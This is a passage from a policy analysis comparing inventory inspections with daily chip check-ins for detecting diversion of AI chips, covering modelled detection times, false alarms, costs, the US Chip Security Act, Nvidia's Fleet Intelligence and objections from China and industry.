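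Cost estimates from other groups help explain the result. IAPS's later estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks, at $25,000 a year each, implies a worldwide cost of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Aarne and Grunewald's auditors would cost about $2.5 million a year for every million chips. Auditing one million chips would therefore cost about as much as the cheapest set of landmarks, but auditing 22 million would cost about $55 million a year, four to 22 times as much as the landmarks, because the same landmarks can serve more chips at little extra cost. CSET likewise expects pings to scale better than inspections as companies deploy more chips.

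The simulation ranked the methods by detections per dollar, regardless of how long detection took. A method that finds 1,000 chips after a year ranks the same as an equally expensive one that finds them in a week. False alarms would affect the ranking only through the cost of investigating them. All 10 million scenarios were runs of one model, so running more of them wouldn't correct any mistake in how the model works.

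CSET's inspections are also much narrower than production reconciliation. They are meant to locate exported chips, so they would not reveal the 6,000 dies the fab hid in the earlier example. Exported chips are also scattered among many buyers, whereas an inspector at a consolidated site could check thousands in one visit. In a separate cost comparison, CSET still concludes that pings would probably work best with a small number of physical inspections.

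### One fleet, two methods

To compare speed and false alarms, suppose that a fleet of a million chips loses 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of them. The results depend on the following assumptions:

- Owners have installed and enrolled every chip, with 10,000 at each of 100 sites.
- The thief takes all the chips at one random moment and leaves them disconnected.
- Inspectors arrive without warning every 90 days, ask for randomly chosen serial numbers and recognise every substitute.
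- The ledger is wrong about one chip in 1,000 for innocent reasons. This rate is a guess.
- Chips check in daily, and the verifier waits 14 days after a missed check-in.
- Five per cent of chips fail for good or retire each year, and repairs take as long as in the earlier example. Together these cause about 139 false alarms a day.
- The verifier has not yet consulted any repair or disposal records.

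The table shows how many serial numbers to check at each inspection for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss, based on the sampling rule explained earlier.

| Chips stolen | Ledger: checks per quarter | Ledger: mean detection time | Ledger: false alarms per quarter | Check-ins: mean detection time | Check-ins: false alarms per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23,000 | 55 days | 23 | 14.5 days | 12,500 |
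| 1,000 | 2,300 | 55 days | 2 | 14.5 days | 12,500 |
| 10,000 | 230 | 55 days | Fewer than 1 | 14.5 days | 12,500 |

Check-ins detect diversion about 40 days sooner, but they produce more than 500 times as many false alarms as even the largest inspection sample. They also detect thefts of any size equally fast, whereas inspectors making only 2,300 checks a quarter would need about 13 months to detect the loss of 100 chips.

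Check-ins raise more false alarms partly because they examine more chips. Inspectors who make 23,000 checks look at 2.3 per cent of the fleet. If they checked all million chips, they would find about 1,000 wrong entries, so check-ins still raise about 12 times as many false alarms per chip examined. Some of that difference would remain however good the records were, because a dead chip in its rack can't send a message, but an inspector can still find it.

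The share of alarms that are real matters more to the people handling them. The next table shows how much repair and disposal records would help if all the thefts happened within one quarter.

| Chips stolen | Ledger mismatches that are real | Silence alarms that are real, without records | If records explain 90% of innocent silences | If records explain 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 0.8% | 7% | 44% |
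| 1,000 | 50% | 7% | 44% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 44% | 89% | 99% |

The same share of alarms is real under both methods when records explain about 92 per cent of innocent silences. Above that, check-ins are faster and a larger share of their alarms is real. Check-ins would also match reconciliation's share if chips proved more durable. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year, they would cause only about 1,300 false alarms a quarter before anyone consulted the records. If the ledger were wrong about one chip in 80, its discrepancies would be no more likely to indicate diversion than the unexplained silences.

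These shares come from judging each alarm on its own, so they understate how easy it would be to spot a crude theft of 100 chips from one site. A site that normally has one or two alarms a day would suddenly have about 100.

### How much the extra 40 days matter

At the speed assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, 1,000 H100s could finish a banned training run in 12 days, which is sooner than either method would raise an alarm on average. A hundred H100s would need 117 days, so both methods would normally raise an alarm in time. If stolen chips could start work immediately, the faster method's average of 14.5 days, compared with 55 for the slower one, would change the outcome only for thefts of about 210 to 800 chips.

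The difference matters more if the thief needs time to install the chips somewhere else. If installation took 30 days, the silence alarm would come before the chips did any work, however many were taken. The ledger's alarm would come that early, on average, only if the thief took fewer than about 460 chips.

Check-ins also detect diversion late if nobody reads the messages promptly. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 it would require *neoclouds* (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool. According to Voltgrid News, the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. At the failure rate assumed above, 100,000 chips would cause about 14 false alarms a day.

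Nvidia did not say whether BIS would receive the data between audits. A stolen chip would become overdue after 14.5 days on average. If an outside verifier saw the list of silent chips only at a quarterly audit, another 45 days would pass on average before the verifier learned of it. The total of about 60 days is slightly longer than the ledger's 55.

### From the fab to the crusher

So far we have considered only thefts of installed chips. For thefts at other stages, we also assume that the fab reconciles its dies every month and takes ten days to do it. Buyers must confirm receipt within 40 days of dispatch, and owners must check in new chips within 60. We also assume that owners who report a chip as broken must hand it over for supervised destruction within 30 days.

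| Stage of theft | Ledger alarm | Silence alarm | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before enrolment | 25 days after the theft, on average | None | Ledger |
| In transit | 40 days after dispatch | 74 days after dispatch | Ledger |
| After installation | 55 days after the theft, on average | 14.5 days after the theft, on average | Silence |
| At disposal | 30 days after the owner reports the chip as broken | None, because the report explains the silence | Ledger |

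The ledger detects diversion sooner at three of the four stages, but a chip spends nearly all its life in the fourth, installed in a data centre. How much weight to give each stage depends on when diversion is most likely. In the best-documented cases, smugglers diverted chips before they were installed at the stated destination, which favours the ledger. Under a treaty, a government that already had a million chips in its data centres might find it easier to divert some of those, which would favour check-ins.

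A ledger built only on export records would lose track of a chip when the first buyer resold it, so the ledger also needs a record of each later sale. CNAS (2025) suggests that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of owner.

The 40 days could be much shorter if someone travelled with the chips. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies used to have employees watch a production run at the fab, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. An honest escort would notice a missing crate within hours. But the practice was expensive, open to abuse and would be hard to extend to millions of chips. Hidden trackers like those Reason described give a similarly fast warning more cheaply.

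Check-ins could also detect diversion in transit sooner if the verifier set an earlier deadline. Requiring the first message within 26 days of dispatch would bring the silence alarm forward to day 40, the same day as the ledger's. However, this would penalise buyers whose buildings weren't ready, and a stockpile like the one in Hong Kong would set off alarms more than a month earlier.

An owner can explain a working chip's missed check-ins by falsely reporting it as broken. In this fleet, 50,000 chips fail or are retired each year, so 100 false reports would raise the total by only 0.2 per cent. Requiring the owner to hand over the chip would expose the false report. A check-in system could include this requirement, but the protection would then come from counting chips, as in production reconciliation.

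### A reseller who can't alter the chips

A reseller can forge receipts, swap labels and unplug servers, but can't copy a private key. Many smugglers seem to be resellers of this kind. In November 2025, for example, US prosecutors accused four people of running a Florida front company that had received $4 million from Chinese firms, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026).

A case that Bloomberg uncovered shows how the two methods might perform against this kind of smuggler. According to AI Frontiers, more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months, or about 44 a day if the shipments were evenly spaced. With the deadlines above, the first missed check-in would have raised an alarm on day 74, by which time the company would have received about 3,200 chips.

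The ledger's receipts would have been useless if the pharmaceutical company had confirmed every delivery. If inspectors had visited each new buyer at a random time in its first quarter, they would have reached this company after 45 days on average, when about 2,000 chips had passed through it. They would have asked to see a data centre, which a drug company would have struggled to produce. Inspections could therefore have detected the diversion sooner than check-ins, but only if inspectors had gone to that company instead of choosing serial numbers at random from the whole fleet.

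The result would be different if the buyer had installed the chips, passed a few check-ins and then sent them elsewhere. Each batch would have set off an alarm about 14.5 days after it was removed. The reseller couldn't make the chips respond from the right place, so it would have to claim that they were in storage or under repair. An inspector could test that claim by asking to see a few of the chips switched on.

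Inspectors also need to arrive without much warning. The March 2026 version of the US Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips, accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one of about four safeguards. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, rightly objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits aren't necessarily unannounced.

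In the model, if a diverter had enough notice to bring the stolen chips back for an inspection, the ledger would have almost no chance of exposing the theft, however many serial numbers inspectors checked. Daily check-ins would make it impractical to bring the chips back each time, especially across a border.

### A state that controls the site

A state has more ways to defeat check-ins. If it extracted the keys of 1,000 chips, which Tee and Happel suggest might be possible, a single computer at the declared site could sign check-ins for all of them, and no missed check-ins would raise an alarm.

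The ledger can also fail, because inspectors may mistake a replica for a working chip. The next table assumes that a state has taken 1,000 of the million chips and replaced each with a replica, and that inspectors make 2,300 checks a quarter. The last column shows how likely the state must be to have copied the keys for the ledger to have a better chance than check-ins of detecting the theft within 90 days.

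| Share of replicas that inspectors recognise | Chance of detection at each inspection | Ledger's mean detection time | The ledger is more likely to detect the theft if the chance of copied keys exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 55 days | 10% |
| 50% | 68% | 87 days | 32% |
| 10% | 21% | 13 months | 79% |

The ranking therefore depends mainly on whether the verifier can trust a chip's identity. If a reseller is diverting chips, the chance of copied keys may be close to zero, and check-ins detect diversion of installed chips about 40 days sooner. Baker and colleagues thought the security features of current and next-generation chips would probably fail against a determined state. With a 50 per cent chance of copied keys, the ledger does better if inspectors recognise at least three in ten replicas. That seems achievable if inspectors can open a server and run a test on it, but not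 if they only read labels.

The state wouldn't need to copy keys if it moved the chips only a few kilometres. Pings can't detect so short a move, so only the ledger would raise an alarm.

A state could also refuse to admit the inspectors. The refusal would alert the verifier at once but leave it with no count of the chips, as happened with Iran's uranium. Check-ins might still provide some information if the state left the chips connected and hadn't copied their keys.

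### The cost of resolving an alarm

An inspector who can't find a listed chip is already in the building and can ask the staff where it is, so most of the ledger's cost comes from the checks themselves. Check-in messages cost almost nothing, and most of the expense is in finding out why a chip stopped sending them.

CNAS estimated that each extra check in its postal programme would cost about $200. The next table applies that figure to each serial-number check and to each silence alarm that records don't explain. It leaves out the fixed cost of running either system.

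| Chips the verifier wants to detect | Ledger checks per quarter | Cost of silence alarms per quarter, without records | Records must explain this share of silences for the costs to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4.6 million | $2.5 million | None; check-ins are already cheaper |
| 1,000 | $460,000 | $2.5 million | 82% |
| 10,000 | $46,000 | $2.5 million | 98% |

If the verifier cares only about industrial-scale diversions, a few hundred serial-number checks are cheaper than check-ins unless the repair records are nearly perfect. Check-ins become better value as the diversion gets smaller. CSET's result that pings are always more cost-effective may therefore not apply to a verifier who only needs to catch very large diversions.

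Some alarms would cost much less than $200. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that accurate location reports could reduce the burden on owners by letting them show that nobody has diverted their chips. An owner who had forgotten to reconnect a server could plug it in and clear eight alarms in a few minutes. But this would rarely help after a 14-day grace period, because 137 of the 139 false alarms a day in the model come from chips that have failed or been retired and can't send another message.

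Other alarms would cost much more because someone would have to travel. Aarne and Grunewald's figures imply that each site visit costs about $3,000, so visiting separately for each of the 12,500 false alarms would cost nearly $38 million a quarter. If an inspector instead went to each of the 100 sites once a month and checked the 40 or so alarms that had built up there, the visits would cost about $900,000 a quarter. Waiting for a visit would add 15 days on average, so the verifier would confirm a theft about 30 days after it happened, which is still sooner than the ledger's first alarm.

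Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar arrangement, with pings as the first check and a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. Besides costing money, a false alarm under a treaty might lead one government to demand entry to another's military laboratory, and a few mistaken demands could make the next one much easier to refuse.

### Cameras and guards at the exits

The ledger is slow to detect diversion after installation because inspectors come only once a quarter. At a consolidated site, cameras and exit checks could monitor for removals every day. Nobody seems to have published detection rates for such monitoring at AI data centres, so the following figures are illustrative.

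Suppose a thief removes eight-chip servers in one night, ten to a van. Each vanload has the same independent chance of being detected, and an alarm reaches the verifier within a day. If no van is detected, the verifier has to rely on the quarterly inspection, with its usual average delay of 55 days.

| Chips stolen | Vanloads | Mean detection time if each load has a 10% chance of detection | Mean detection time if each load has a 50% chance |
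|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 45 days | 15 days |
| 1,000 | 13 | 15 days | 1 day |
| 10,000 | 125 | 1 day | 1 day |

Fairly poor exit monitoring could therefore match a check-in system's detection time of 14.5 days for a theft of 1,000 chips and easily beat it for a theft of 10,000. To match check-ins on a theft of 100, the guards would have to catch about half of all vanloads, and the fallback would still need 23,000 serial-number checks a quarter.

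Production reconciliation would probably cause a manageable number of false alarms. If every failed chip and every chip needing manual repair left the building, about 370 would leave each day. If 1 per cent of them had mistakes in their paperwork, there would be about 330 false alarms a quarter. Ten cameras at each site, each breaking once a year, would add 250 interruptions a quarter. The total of 580 is less than 5 per cent of the false alarms from check-ins, though a broken camera might force inspectors to recount part of a site.

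Guards would cost more than either method alone. Staffing one post day and night takes about five people, so one post at each of the 100 sites would need 500. At an assumed $100,000 each per year, they would cost $50 million a year, which is 20 times as much as Aarne and Grunewald's auditors but only about 0.1 per cent of the chips' purchase price. Guarding fewer, larger sites would cost less, but guarding the same million chips would be impractical if they were spread over thousands of offices.

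The assumption most likely to fail is that each vanload has an independent chance of being detected. A bribed guard could let all 13 vans through, and a state that controlled the camera network could replay an ordinary night's footage while it emptied the building. The verifier would need its own staff at the exits and cameras that signed their recordings. Otherwise, the mean detection time would go back to 55 days, or longer if the replicas in the racks were convincing enough.

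## What would each method require before it could be used?

Inspectors could count AI chips with today's tools, but only where governments let them in. Check-ins need software that owners agree to install. If the owner is a hostile state, they also need chips more secure than today's. The US Chip Security Act, which Congress is preparing to pass as part of its annual defence bill, may be the first law to require either method.

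### The Chip Security Act

Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster lead the bill in the House of Representatives, according to FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*). The Super Micro charges a week earlier had made the bill seem more urgent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

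The Department of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced AI chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. In May 2025 the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) defined this very loosely, as any security mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or any physical one. By July a draft filed with the House Rules Committee specifically included audits and inventories, and the version that the Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 kept them. The later text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed for the defence bill accepts any of these:

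- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved destination
- periodic confirmation by a US-headquartered company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- ping-based location verification
- any other mechanism that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip to a forbidden country

Under the bill's second option, called "attestation", a company, not a chip, would sign the statement. To use this option, a US company would have to keep secure control of the chips throughout their operation, repair and disposal. The department could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so the law could pass without settling the choice between audits and pings.

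The table gives the deadlines in the June 2026 text. The dates assume that the law takes effect on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Department recommends mechanisms to Congress | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Department proposes regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule, with mechanisms required on exported chips | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
| First review of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
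| Department may require mechanisms from the first review | 2 years after that review | 31 December 2030 |

The original bill allowed 180 days for the first mechanisms. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened this to a year. The department would repeat its review annually for three more years, so it could still be adding requirements in 2033.

The March version said the final rule had to make companies tell the export-control agency, BIS, whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place. The June text is weaker because it lets the department decide whether to require these reports. Without them, people outside the companies involved might never learn of a missed check-in. If the department did require reports, it would have to allow a "reasonable time", of unspecified length, to repair the mechanism before a report was due.

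Even the stronger version would cover only part of what a treaty verifier needs. It would exempt chips inside the United States and apply to chips already abroad only when someone re-exported or transferred them. Companies that make chips but don't design them, such as TSMC, would not have to provide security mechanisms. The department could ask them for records and keep a registry of every exported chip's location and user, but it wouldn't have to. Rehman argues that the registry should be compulsory, partly because treaty verifiers could use it later.

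The House passed its defence bill on 22 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). Support for chip restrictions grew in November after a spy scandal involving Nvidia (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the final defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the package within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law, although its final wording could differ from the June text.

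### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does part of what a check-in system would need to do. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 and offers it free to the owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre chips. A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia, the agent sends its cloud service a continuous stream of readings on power use, temperature, errors and how busy each chip is. The customer sees these on a dashboard, which can group servers by the site where the customer enrolled them.

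Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the chip also signs measurements of its firmware. Nvidia checks them and returns a pass or fail. The customer can download an inventory with the latest results, which would give an auditor a list to start from.

These signed checks work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. H100s and H200s belong to the older Hopper generation, so their owners can use Fleet Intelligence to monitor them but not to check their integrity. These older chips can still sign a report through Nvidia's separate attestation service, but a verifier would have to schedule the reports itself.

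The software can also estimate a chip's location from how long messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide, citing Reuters, reports that this is about as accurate as guessing a location from an internet address. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

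Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence began as an optional service, and Tom's Hardware noted that this could limit its value against smugglers, who have no reason to install it. Nvidia now plans to require it for neoclouds outside the United States, but the customer still runs the agent and receives the alerts. A treaty verifier would need its own copy of the daily results and a rule that no owner could leave the service without an inspection.

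Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that outsiders can see what it collects. An owner could therefore alter the agent to send false power readings, but the altered agent could not produce a valid firmware report without the chip's private key.

### Is tracking feasible?

Rep. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet the bill's location requirements. He recalled that when technical safeguards came up, they responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

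The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America).

Neither account is independent, since Foster sponsors the bill and the association represents companies that would have to comply with it. They may also have been answering different questions. Nvidia can already estimate the location of a cooperative customer's chips, and the small test on H100s described earlier worked. But no public test has covered millions of chips made by several companies, with some owners trying to cheat. It is therefore fair to call pings untested at that scale, but it is harder to defend calling the whole bill infeasible, because it would let the department accept audits instead.

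In March 2024 Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, said that someone would have to show that tracking was workable before the agency tried to require it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *No Plans to Mandate Location, Tech Monitoring of Chip Exports* (2024). The Act would instead give the department 210 days to find workable mechanisms and a year to impose them. The first mechanisms would have to use techniques that were already feasible when the law took effect, so they couldn't depend on a more secure chip whose design was unfinished.

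### How long inspections would take to start

Inspections need less technology but more cooperation. Nuclear inspectors waited 19 years for permission to sample the waste tanks at Tokai, and the 1997 Additional Protocol gave them wider access only in states that accepted it.

The verifier would also need a first count it could trust. MIRI's draft treaty allows 120 days for the first register. If inspectors read every serial number themselves, at ten minutes a chip, a stock of 22 million chips would take about 3.7 million hours. If each inspector worked 600 hours in the 120 days, this would take about 6,100 inspectors, or about 760 if they could read all eight chips in a server at once. Even 760 is nearly three times the size of the IAEA's inspectorate.

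Owners would therefore have to count most of the chips themselves. Inspectors could check a sample of the owners' lists. But to find chips that owners had left off, the verifier would have to compare the lists with manufacturers' sales records and trace chips that buyers had resold. That could easily take longer than 120 days, especially where a reseller had closed or kept poor records.

Fabs already log the test result for each die, so the factory accounts could start fairly quickly once inspectors had access. The first complete balance would still take at least three months, because an advanced wafer spends that long in production. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long a fab would need to add supervised storage and destruction for rejected dies.

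### How long secure check-ins would take

If chip owners cooperate, daily check-ins could begin with software like Fleet Intelligence. A treaty would need mechanisms that can withstand attacks by a state. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated in 2024 that these would take two to five years to develop.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI kept that range of two to five years in November 2025 because they still distrusted existing chips. The wait would last until 2026 to 2029 if counted from 2024, or until late 2027 to late 2030 if counted from MIRI's draft.

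Check-ins have since become more practical. Nvidia's two newest chip generations can pass a signed check every day, and Tee and Happel's hardware fingerprints have worked in small tests. But neither has been tested against a well-funded laboratory trying to copy a key. Until someone publishes such a test, there is little reason to shorten MIRI's estimate.

The Chip Security Act may not speed this up much, because it would not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to chips. Its annual reviews could help indirectly, because each would require the department to estimate the cost of defeating the available mechanisms on a large scale. A treaty verifier would also need that estimate to judge whether a state could afford to cheat.

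Older chips would also keep working after secure ones went on sale. The next table shows how much of the world's computing capacity they would still provide if every new chip were secure and nobody retired an old one. The first row uses the recent growth rate, and the second assumes much slower growth.

| Growth in total capacity | Older chips' share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
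|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold a year | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| 1.3-fold a year | 77% | 59% | 46% |

The slower rate may be more realistic under a treaty, because an agreement to limit AI computing would probably reduce chip production. Older chips would then remain a large part of the stock for years, and inspectors would have to count them by hand. Waiting for secure chips before signing an agreement would also add to the stock of older chips. Two more years of growth at the recent rate would increase it from 20 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 to about 135 million.

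### What each side would have to reveal

Governments and companies may care less about the delay than about what the verifier would learn.

| Subject | Production reconciliation | Check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | Wafers started, working dies and therefore yield | Number of chip identities issued |
| Customers | Every buyer and later owner | Every enrolled owner |
| Sites | Exact address, room layout and chips in each rack | Approximate location, sometimes only the country |
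| Operations | Repairs, disposals and movements of chips | Outages, firmware versions and hours online |

Reconciliation would expose more of a company's business than chip check-ins would. Rivals could use a fab's yield to estimate its costs, and its delivery records would show who was buying chips and how many. Inspectors walking through a data centre would also see its cooling, cabling and guards. A government might accept this at a commercial site but refuse it at a military laboratory.

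A basic check-in would disclose less at any one time, because the verifier needs only the chip's identity, the state of its firmware, the time and a rough location. But months of check-ins would show when a site expanded, when its power failed and how long its repairs took. A complete system would also need much of the factory information to find chips that nobody had enrolled.

Fleet Intelligence collects far more data than a verifier would need to find missing chips. If its readings showed 10,000 H100s working steadily for 30 days, a rival could use the speed assumed in MIRI's draft treaty to work out that the owner had probably done about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, enough to suggest a large training run and its approximate size. The verifier could avoid learning this by accepting the daily signed report without the readings on power and activity.

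Who runs the server also matters. Fleet Intelligence sends its data to Nvidia, an American company, and a Chinese data centre would have good reason to object. Some countries restrict the transfer of data abroad, and the Chip Security Act would require the department to explain how its rules could work in those countries. Under a treaty, an international body could receive the messages, but it would still depend on each chipmaker's certificates, so American officials would have to trust identities issued by Huawei, and Chinese officials would have to trust those issued by Nvidia. Inspectors who count chips in person would depend much less on either company.

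### Objections from China and the industry

China objected to tracking before any law required it. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors.

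Nvidia has since said that Fleet Intelligence has no kill switch, according to Mujtaba in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*. The agent can read a server's condition but can't change its settings. The Act would not direct the department to require a kill switch or a location lock, but it would leave the department's other export powers intact. It would not clearly prohibit a future order to disable chips, so it offers limited reassurance to Chinese buyers who worry about one.

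In July 2026 Beijing broadened its criticism, denouncing the three chip measures proposed for the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If tracking persuaded Chinese companies to buy from Huawei instead, a check-in system based on Nvidia chips would cover less of China's computing. The Act might make little difference to those purchases, though, because another of the three measures would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

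Nvidia also raised a civil liberties concern. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, compared proposals for compulsory controls in chips to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. The device gave the authorities a way to read private messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government abandoned the plan. Reber argued that hidden controls would give hackers a new target, but he accepted optional software that the user controls.

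This is a stronger argument against a remote kill switch than against a daily signed message, which gives the verifier no control over the chip. But a central record of where every advanced chip is would still be valuable to spies and saboteurs. The Act would limit the intrusion on ordinary people by covering only products designed or marketed for data centres, not gaming computers.

Some opponents worry mainly about sales. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argues that Congress should leave the chip measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the US chip industry. Supporters reply that tracking could help exporters. Huizenga's original bill suggested that reliable checks would allow more flexible export rules, with faster and larger shipments to friendly countries. Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that exporting advanced chips at all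 requires confidence that the Chinese military won't get them (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

Countries that want to buy American chips have a reason to accept tracking, but China has little reason to if it can't buy the best ones anyway. The Act also places no reciprocal requirements on data centres inside the United States. A treaty would have to include them, and American companies that support tracking chips in Malaysia might object to Chinese inspectors reading serial numbers in Texas.
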